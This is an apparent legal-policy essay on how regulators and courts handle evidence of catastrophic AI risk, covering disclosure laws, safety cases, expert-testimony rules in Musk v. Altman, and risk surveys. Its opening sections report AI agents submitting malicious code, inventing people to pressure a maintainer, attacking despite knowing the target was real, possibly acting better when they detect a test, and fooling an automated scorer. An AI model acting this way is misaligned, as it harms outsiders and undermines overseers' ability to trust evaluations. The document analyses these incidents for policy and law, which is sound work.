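The second incident happened during a government test in July 2026, when AISI ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

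The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions.

Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate applies only to one challenge under permissive conditions, so a litigant who presented it as the model's general rate of misconduct would be misrepresenting it. The runs were also not fully independent, since AISI found that later agents had picked up accounts and instructions left behind by an earlier one.

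The institute then ran controlled experiments, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

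The difference between the model's answers and its actions may be the most useful finding for a court, because it means a developer cannot show that a model is safe just by asking it what it would do.

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent. No other model exceeded 8 percent, and two never tried. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave better when it believes the targets are real. Several newer Claude models attacked rarely or never, but they often suspected that the researchers were testing whether they act as their developers intend, and they might behave worse without that suspicion. The researchers therefore could not say whether the newer models were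 better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

Together, the incident and the experiments establish that a frontier model can deceive and attack strangers to finish a task, and that this was not an isolated case. But all of the evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges, and it doesn't show that such an attack would succeed against a well-defended target or kill anyone.

### Laws that make developers produce evidence

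OpenAI agreed to give METR access, and AISI tests models with the developers' cooperation. Neither investigation depended on a statute, but several recent laws require some disclosure.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law sets thresholds for severity but not for probability, so a company and a prosecutor could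 disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 risk is "material".

California law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. But the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so two companies' assessments may not be comparable.

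The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and most of its categories require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. This probably does not cover the UK incident, in which Mythos 5 deceived strangers. The Hugging Face attack is a closer case, but OpenAI could argue that its agents were trying to fool an automated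 scorer, which is not the kind of monitoring the law covers. The law may therefore exclude many near misses, which are among the best evidence about rare disasters.

It also covers few companies. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes models trained with less computing, however capable they are. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that it covers about five to eight companies. The incident reports and internal risk summaries these companies send to the state are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027. That exemption does not by itself stop a litigant from seeking the same facts from the developer in discovery.

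New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments have since brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An earlier version covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That wording could exclude the unlikely disasters that courts most need evidence about.

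The EU AI Act gives regulators more power to check the information they receive. It presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce those risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

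A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Meta declined to sign. An American court may have trouble getting these reports, because the Act requires officials to protect confidential business information.

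### Outside auditors

An outside auditor could check what a developer reports, but American law does not yet require audits for frontier AI. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the law.

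The federal government has instead relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards to measure the companies against. In early December, courts had no audits under the accord to consider.

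A company can also withdraw voluntary access. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 in September, the first time it had done so with a new model.

Even a developer that wants to find every incident can miss one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. It found a fourth only when it was assembling transcripts for METR and noticed a set that its search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The outside request improved the company's records before METR had read any of them.

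### Should regulators wait for better evidence?

Much of the argument over AI law concerns how much evidence a government should have before it acts. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard can keep the evidence from coming to light. A legislature that won't require disclosure until it sees proof of danger may never see the proof if it is in company files. They compare this with the tobacco industry, which fought regulation for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled. They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to release and researchers find it easier to study familiar harms than unprecedented ones. They recommend starting with rules that produce information, such as incident reporting, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection.

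Bommasani and colleagues (2025) give evidence a more central place in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. They want policy to follow scientific understanding rather than hype, and they worry about what counts as credible evidence. But they also want policy to help produce evidence faster, through testing before release, more transparency and legal protection for outside researchers. The two papers largely agree on disclosure rules, though Casper and colleagues are more worried that calls for evidence will become an excuse for delay.

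Some people would delay even disclosure rules. They reasonably argue that early rules can target the wrong thing. SB 53's computing threshold may turn out to be a poor guide to which models are dangerous, and reports without common standards can be expensive to produce and provide little evidence. These problems are a good reason to revise such rules often, but a weak reason not to ask for information at all. SB 53 already requires an annual review of its definitions. An order to hand over incident records, like the testing order in *Chemical Manufacturers*, should require much less support than an order to stop building a model.

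### Safety cases

A safety case goes further than disclosure by requiring the developer to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer might make: that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

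A developer that wants to release a model and relies on controls would have to state which attacks the controls must stop, show how they performed against determined attempts to get past them, and list its assumptions. After July 2026, a regulator would have good reason to demand evidence that the developer's test agents cannot communicate with each other, rather than accept this as an assumption.

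The main legal effect of requiring an adequate safety case before release is to move the burden of proof to the developer, as a licensing law does. If nobody can show whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, the developer loses. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has such a requirement. The model reports under the European Code of Practice come closest.

The usual objection is that the developer then writes the record everyone else relies on. It chooses the tests, the assumptions and the dangers to discuss, and it has a great deal of money at stake. This kind of reliance has failed before. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had recently helped prepare a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the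 aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. The safety case missed the hazard that probably caused the fire, and the independent adviser did not catch the failures.

The objection is serious, but having no safety case is often worse, because the developer still controls the evidence and doesn't have to explain it. A written argument at least gives critics specific claims to attack, and if an incident later contradicts one of them, a court can ask what the company knew when it made the claim. The Nimrod inquiry suggests that an adviser's signature is not a sufficient check. A regulator would need access to the underlying transcripts, the right to run its own tests, and staff expert enough to notice a danger the developer had left out.

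## Deciding which expert testimony may be heard

A regulator can read a developer's test records and decide for itself how much weight to give them. In court, an expert usually has to explain such records to the jury, and the judge must first decide whether the jury may hear that expert. This duty is called gatekeeping. If the judge excludes a plaintiff's only expert on a necessary point, the case can end before trial because the plaintiff has no way to prove that point.

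The judge assesses how the expert reached the opinion and does not have to agree with the opinion itself. If an expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, the party calling that expert has to show that the reasoning behind the figure is more likely than not to be reliable.

### The American tests, from *Frye* to *Engilis*

The oldest test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the D.C. Circuit refused to admit evidence from an early lie detector because the method was not generally accepted in its field. This test spares judges from assessing the science themselves, but it keeps out good new work until most of the field accepts it.

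The Supreme Court dropped *Frye* for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. It held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony, and that judges must check for themselves that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. The Court suggested several factors, none decisive on its own: whether the theory is testable and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it for publication, how often the method goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

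In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs in the transformers he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies of mice, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony. A judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered", the Court wrote, and need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word. The Court also held that appeals courts should overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion. Two trial judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same AI expert, and an appeals court could uphold both.

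*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended gatekeeping to experts who rely on experience rather than science. The expert in that case had examined a burst tyre. Judges apply the test flexibly to such witnesses, depending on the field.

The rule-makers wrote these three decisions into Rule 702 in 2000, but some courts still left juries to decide whether an expert's opinion had a sufficient factual basis. An amendment in December 2023 therefore clarified that the party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

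The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, addressed the amended rule in August 2025. Peter Engilis had sprayed the weedkiller Roundup at his Florida homes for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert, an oncologist, ruled out obesity as a cause because a fact sheet listed Engilis as not obese. Under questioning, the oncologist conceded that he could not say whether Engilis had been obese. He then argued that obesity does not cause this cancer, citing his own experience and an article he had found on Google the night before. In *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*, Judge Christen (2025) upheld the exclusion of the oncologist's opinion. Engilis had no other evidence of what had caused his cancer, so Monsanto won without a trial.

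Christen also wrote that there is "no presumption in favor of admission". This matters for AI because several of the largest developers are headquartered in California. Faegre Drinker's *Clearing the Weeds* (2025) reports that the trial judge in the Roundup litigation once said the Ninth Circuit seemed "more tolerant of shaky expert opinions" than other circuits. That reputation is now a poor guide to how the court will rule. In November, the Ninth Circuit (2025) cited *Engilis* in upholding the exclusion of another expert, who had given no factual or methodological basis for his opinion on causation.

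States set their own rules. New York and Illinois still apply the general acceptance test. California applies it to new scientific techniques, and its judges must also exclude all speculative expert opinions under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). In that case, the state's supreme court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had projected hundreds of millions of dollars in lost profits by assuming that a small maker of dental implants would have become a world leader. The nonprofits that want to freeze frontier AI sued under California law, and their experts will also predict a future unlike the past, so *Sargon* may matter more to them than *Daubert*.

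### Applying the *Daubert* factors to AI catastrophe

An expert opinion that AI could cause a catastrophe includes claims about what a model can do, how it behaves, whether safeguards hold, and how often the combination would end in disaster. The *Daubert* factors apply very differently to the last claim than to the first three.

| Factor | Capabilities, behaviour and failures of safeguards | Probability of a catastrophe |
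|---|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers can run the model again and count the results | Nobody can run the event, and a few safe years barely count against the claim |
| Peer review and publication | Some papers, but companies and institutes publish much of the best evidence as their own reports | Many published arguments, with little data for a reviewer to check |
| Error rate | Researchers can estimate it from repeated runs | Unknown |
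| Standards | Fairly developed for capabilities, much less so for misbehaviour | None that the field agrees on |
| General acceptance | Wide agreement that models can deceive and hack in tests | Experts disagree sharply |

The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 is a good example of the middle column. The model's rate of unauthorised actions was 21 percent over 43 runs. If the runs had been fully independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 11 to 35 percent. The real uncertainty is wider, but a judge can see where the number came from and an opposing expert can repeat the test.

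Years without a catastrophe are a weak test of an expert's estimate of extinction risk. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction by AI in the next ten years at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. Survival through the decade would be only 1.11 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first (99.9 percent against 90 percent), so it would hardly help a judge choose between them.

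Researchers can test some of the steps in between on safe substitutes. For example, they can measure whether an agent can copy itself onto other machines in a sealed network, or whether a model helps novices do laboratory work with a harmless microbe. An expert's theory may also predict smaller events that should happen before the disaster. If someone explained in 2024 why agents given impossible tasks would break out of their test environment, the Hugging Face attack supports the mechanism they described, but it doesn't show how often the disaster would occur.

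The general acceptance test is easy to misapply to claims of catastrophic AI harm. Courts ask whether a field accepts the expert's method, not whether many researchers share the expert's worry. Widespread worry may show that the danger deserves study, but a judge can't learn from it how any of those researchers arrived at a probability of 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

### From a test result to a disaster

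*Joiner* is the best comparison for arguments that start from AI tests, because the experts in that case also had real data and drew a much larger conclusion from it. The table sets the gaps in their evidence beside those an AI expert would face.

| Gap in *Joiner* | Similar gap in a claim about AI |
|---|---|
| The mice were infants and Joiner was an adult human | The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell |
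| Researchers injected massive, concentrated doses, while Joiner had much weaker exposure | Testers switched off cyber filters that ordinary users face |
| The mice developed a different kind of cancer | The agents stole data and submitted malicious code, and nobody died |
| Researchers who had studied exposed workers would not blame PCBs for their lung cancer | METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse |

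The AI evidence can still be useful despite these gaps. The Supreme Court accepted that experts commonly extrapolate from existing data, and it did not rule out relying on animal studies. But when the companies pointed out how the studies differed from Joiner's case, his lawyers defended animal studies in general and never explained why these ones supported his experts' opinions.

An AI expert should answer the equivalent criticisms one at a time. To address the missing cyber filters, for example, the expert could test the same model with the filters on or show that attackers regularly get past them. To address the jump from stolen data to deaths, the expert could describe what happened when human hackers disabled hospital systems. Each answer narrows the gap between the evidence and the expert's conclusion, and the judge can see any gap that remains.

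The justices in *Joiner* also disagreed about combining weak evidence. Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, was persuaded that an expert could weigh all the evidence together even if no single study was enough, according to Casebriefs. The majority let the trial judge find the studies insufficient "individually or in combination". In *Ethyl*, the EPA weighed the evidence on lead together, as Stevens would have let an expert do. An agency may therefore be able to act on suggestive AI evidence that a trial judge could keep from a jury.

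Under *Kumho*, an expert can also rely on experience, and *Engilis* offers some support for such testimony about rare events. Christen noted that a doctor's clinical experience may be especially informative, and perhaps necessary, for a rare disease, because there is little research. Somebody who has built and studied AI systems for decades could make the same argument. But the doctors in the earlier case she was discussing had extensive experience of the rare disease itself, and had also used the few existing studies. Nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe. An AI researcher's experience is therefore good support for an opinion about how systems behave or why developers cut corners, but much weaker support for one about how often such behaviour kills millions of people.

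### Russell's four opinions in *Musk v. Altman*

A federal court in Oakland applied these rules to testimony about AI risk in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and others. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and claimed that its leaders broke their commitments to him by turning it into a for-profit business. He offered Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, as an expert on AI safety, and OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell's testimony.

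She ruled on March 25, 2026, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years, then considered his four opinions one by one.

| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted | It bears directly on Musk's theory of the case |
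| 2. Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Admitted | The same |
| 3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks | Admitted | Russell's experience, and evidence of huge private investment |
| 4. If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Excluded | It relied on other people's extinction probabilities, and could unfairly prejudice the jury |

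OpenAI objected that Russell had no opinion on its safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Russell's first two opinions could still help jurors decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. OpenAI also called the third opinion just Russell's "say-so", supported by an anonymous news article. She disagreed, because long experience in an industry can be a sufficient basis for an opinion about how it works.

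The fourth opinion cited estimates of the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction. At a hearing on March 13, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, according to Local News Matters. That compounds to about 10 to 26 percent over the decade. The lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that a risk existed, and confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own.

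That concession probably decided the matter. An expert may rely on other people's work, but under Ninth Circuit precedent may not be a "conduit" for statements by people the other side cannot question. If Russell would not defend the numbers, nobody in the courtroom could explain them under cross-examination.

Gonzalez Rogers gave a second reason, under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Unfair prejudice usually means that the evidence may lead jurors to decide based on emotion. She found that danger "to the extent" the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities. On that reasoning she could have excluded only the probabilities, but she excluded the whole opinion.

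In the same order, the judge admitted a different rough number, an estimate by Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value. OpenAI objected that Wazzan had followed no accepted method, but the judge accepted that valuing a Silicon Valley start-up in such unusual circumstances might require a new one. Wazzan had explained how he reached his range, using Musk's share of the early funding, a proposed division of shares from 2017, Musk's stake in his newer company xAI, and his contributions other than money. The judge left it to the jury to decide whether Wazzan had picked convenient factors.

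Wazzan's estimate wasn't obviously more accurate than an extinction probability, but he had made it himself, and OpenAI's lawyers could question each input. His range was also much less likely to frighten anyone. The comparison suggests that an AI expert can offer a novel, imprecise number in this court if they show how they arrived at it.

### What the jury heard

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again on April 30, before the jury came in. He called it ironic to keep from the jury what he described as scientifically accepted risks, and told the judge, "We all could die because of AI." She answered that Russell "can testify to the risks I've found credible", NTD reported. She also remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite these risks. She said the trial was not about AI's safety risks or whether AI had damaged humanity, although a federal court might hold such a trial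 one day. She told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, Associated Press).

This went further than the written order, which had focused on probabilities taken from other sources. By April 30 the judge also wanted to prevent a long dispute about AI safety in a trial over a charity.

Russell testified on May 4 about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He also described a "winner take all" race in which the first company to build artificial general intelligence would gain a growing lead over everyone else. Musk's side paid him $5,000 an hour. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) pointed out that his testimony did not by itself show that OpenAI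 had broken any particular commitment.

Extinction came up anyway. According to NTD, Musk testified that he had wanted a counterweight to Google because AI might cure all diseases or "could also kill everyone". Rule 702 does not restrict a witness explaining his own motives, and Musk's motives for founding OpenAI were relevant. The jurors therefore heard the most frightening version of the claim from a party with no expertise for the court to test, while the expert could not address it.

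On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once. The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. An appeal about a missed deadline would give that court little reason to review the ruling on Russell, since his fourth opinion had nothing to do with when Musk should have sued.

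### What the ruling leaves open

In *Musk v. Altman*, Gonzalez Rogers admitted an opinion that AI poses "substantial risks" and did not rule that the risk of catastrophe was negligible. She also did not apply the *Daubert* factors to any argument of Russell's own about how a catastrophe might happen. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the case as a finding that AI catastrophe is too speculative for court. Her order does not bind other judges, and Russell later testified for the defence in a state court case, *People v. Kaufmyn*.

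The Rule 403 ruling depends especially heavily on the kind of case. Musk needed to prove what OpenAI's founders had promised and whether they broke the promise. The chance that AI kills everyone was useful background at most, so even a modest danger of prejudice could outweigh its value as evidence. In a suit to stop a company from training a dangerous model, that chance would be the main issue, and a judge could hardly exclude all evidence about it as a distraction.

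The objection to repeating other people's probabilities would also apply in that suit, because an expert who does so is no more reliable when the probabilities matter more. Plaintiffs in a real AI safety case should therefore expect to win the argument about relevance but still have their expert excluded if the report resembles Russell's fourth opinion.

### What a sounder fourth opinion would contain

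Russell's second opinion already covered misuse and malfunction. The fourth needed to explain how those risks could grow into a catastrophe. An expert writing after the incidents of July 2026 would have better material than Russell had in March, and could build the opinion in this order:

1. **The harm and the period.** "Potentially catastrophic" is too vague to test. "An attack by AI agents that kills more than 1,000 people within five years" is specific enough for both sides to argue about.
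2. **What the systems have done.** The expert would give the results of tests and incidents with their conditions, including the ones that weaken the case, such as disabled filters and faulty prompts.
3. **Which safeguards failed.** The message board that OpenAI's test agents used is direct evidence that one safeguard, their isolation, failed. The expert would also say which others remained in place.
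4. **The path from there to deaths.** The expert would name the systems an agent would have to disable, explain how well their owners defend them, and use past outages and human attacks to estimate the damage. This will usually be the weakest part, and the report should admit it.
5. **The expert's own estimate, or none.** If there is a number, it should come with an estimate for each step and the reasons for it. If the evidence does not support a number, the expert can say that the path is real and give the reasons for not ruling it out.
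6. **The best contrary evidence.** This includes models that never attacked in the same tests. In *Engilis*, the expert's report dismissed a possible cause without discussing the research on it.

All of this has to be in the written report. The oncologist's late explanations in *Engilis* did not help him, partly because federal procedure requires experts to disclose their opinions and reasons in advance.

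The expert could still mention what other researchers believe. Rule 703 allows experts to rely on material that is itself inadmissible, if others in their field would reasonably do so. Surveys of extinction probabilities have their own problems, so the expert would have to explain who answered, what the question was and how much weight the answers deserve. Even then, the judge might let the expert rely on the figures but not disclose them to the jury.

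Such an opinion would probably satisfy Rule 702 on the first three points, and the fourth would depend on the quality of the work. The fifth is uncertain. A judge might reasonably admit the reasoning but exclude the final number. In *Musk v. Altman*, even this version might have been excluded, because by the end of April the judge did not want the subject discussed at all.

### Does gatekeeping shut out new dangers?

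Critics can fairly object that these rules favour familiar dangers. Tests, error rates and published studies accumulate after a technology has begun to hurt people. The first plaintiff to warn of a new danger has the least evidence, and in AI cases the defendant holds much of the evidence that exists. If the judge excludes the plaintiff's expert, the defendant wins without showing that its product is safe. If that exclusion was a mistake, later victims of most products can correct it by bringing better studies, but victims of a large enough catastrophe may not be able to.

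The usual reply is that jurors cannot discount an extinction figure. A juror who hears that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone has to imagine their children dying. Defence lawyers can call the number unfounded, but they have no better one to offer, and any probability above zero may still seem intolerable to jurors. OpenAI made a version of this argument in March. The argument may well be right about some jurors, though nobody tested it in that case.

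Courts generally trust jurors with frightening evidence, including in murder trials and cancer cases. A borrowed extinction probability poses a special problem because cross-examination doesn't work on it. A lawyer can ask an oncologist why he ignored a patient's weight, but can ask little of a witness who is reporting somebody else's guess. This is a good reason to exclude the number, but it hardly applies to an explanation of how AI agents escape their controls and what they could damage afterward, because a lawyer can challenge that explanation step by step.

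The reply is also weak when no jury will decide the case. California gives no right to a jury under its Unfair Competition Law, so a judge would decide whether to grant the freeze the nonprofits want. Excluding an extinction figure for fear of its emotional effect would not keep it from the judge, who must read it to rule on it. Judges sitting alone often admit doubtful expert evidence and decide later how much weight to give it, which is usually the better course in a case about catastrophe. They could also appoint their own expert, as Justice Breyer encouraged in *Joiner*.

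Gatekeeping would be fairer to plaintiffs who allege new dangers if judges tested reassuring testimony as strictly as warnings. A defence expert who testifies that the risk of catastrophe is "negligible" or "one in a billion" is also extrapolating from a few years of data to an event that has never happened, and Rule 702 applies to that expert too. If the judge excludes both sides' experts, the defendant may still win, because the plaintiff usually bears the burden of proof. But that ruling would mean only that the plaintiff failed to prove the danger, and nobody should be able to cite it as proof that the system is safe.

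## Weighing probability estimates and disagreement among experts

When a court admits an expert's estimate of the risk, or an agency receives one while writing a rule, the court or agency must decide how much weight to give it. The judge in *Musk v. Altman* did not have to decide this because she excluded the extinction probabilities Russell had cited. Recent estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI range from less than 0.1 percent to 70 percent, so either side can find an estimate that supports its position.

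### How to read "a 5 percent chance of extinction"

The 5 percent figure is the median of 1,321 answers to a question in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers several times since 2016. The group asked people who had published at leading AI conferences how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

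The 5 percent figure covers permanent human powerlessness as well as extinction, so calling it a 5 percent chance of extinction misquotes it. The survey question also had no deadline. A respondent who was sure that AI would leave people alive but permanently powerless 400 years from now should have answered 100 percent.

The median also doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, with a mean of 16.2 percent. Both sides in a lawsuit could describe these answers truthfully, with the plaintiff citing the 16 percent average and the defendant replying that at least half of the researchers said 5 percent or less.

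Only about 15 percent of the invited researchers took part in the survey. We don't know how the others would have answered, but if their average had been 1 percent, the mean for everyone invited would have been about 3 percent instead of 16. Critics have also questioned the surveyors' interests. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* pointed to their links with effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the main threats to humanity.

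The surveyors' best defence is that they asked the question in several ways. Three of the four versions produced a median of 5 percent and the fourth produced 10 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But the fourth covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, which cannot be more likely than disasters caused by AI in any way. Different researchers answered the narrower and broader versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a court should give no weight to the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

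The answers depend even more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. They also answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced a great deal.

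Individual experts' estimates are even harder to compare. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three from people who have worked at leading developers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates average 43 percent, but that figure is not the probability of any one event, because each expert described a different one.

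Even an organization that specializes in forecasting can misreport what it asked experts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects predictions about AI. In November 2025, the institute corrected a report after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The report had presented 23 percent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the figure was the experts' estimate of the share of the panel that would later say progress had been rapid.

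### What surveys and tournaments have found

The panel's newest forecasts of catastrophe date from May and June 2026 and appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period, under both slow and rapid AI progress. For the period to 2100, the median expert estimate was 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. The summary does not give the number of experts who answered, and a lawyer should find that out before relying on these estimates.

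The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave it 70 percent. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, so some harms that count as catastrophic in law may be more likely than not. (The statute also limits how the harm must come about, and many forecasters were thinking of AI errors in critical infrastructure, which it might not cover.)

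*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher estimates for the near future. It describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists rated 24 kinds of AI risk. If governments and companies did nothing new, the specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent by 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

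| Source | Who answered | What would have to happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid progress (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
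| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 answers | AI risk specialists | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |

The gap between 21.5 percent and 1 percent comes largely from the definitions. Ten percent of the world's people is about 800 million, while a financial loss alone could meet the Delphi study's threshold. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were already nearly $21 billion in 2025. A lawyer who tells a court that experts see a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, and lets the judge assume this means mass death, is misusing the study.

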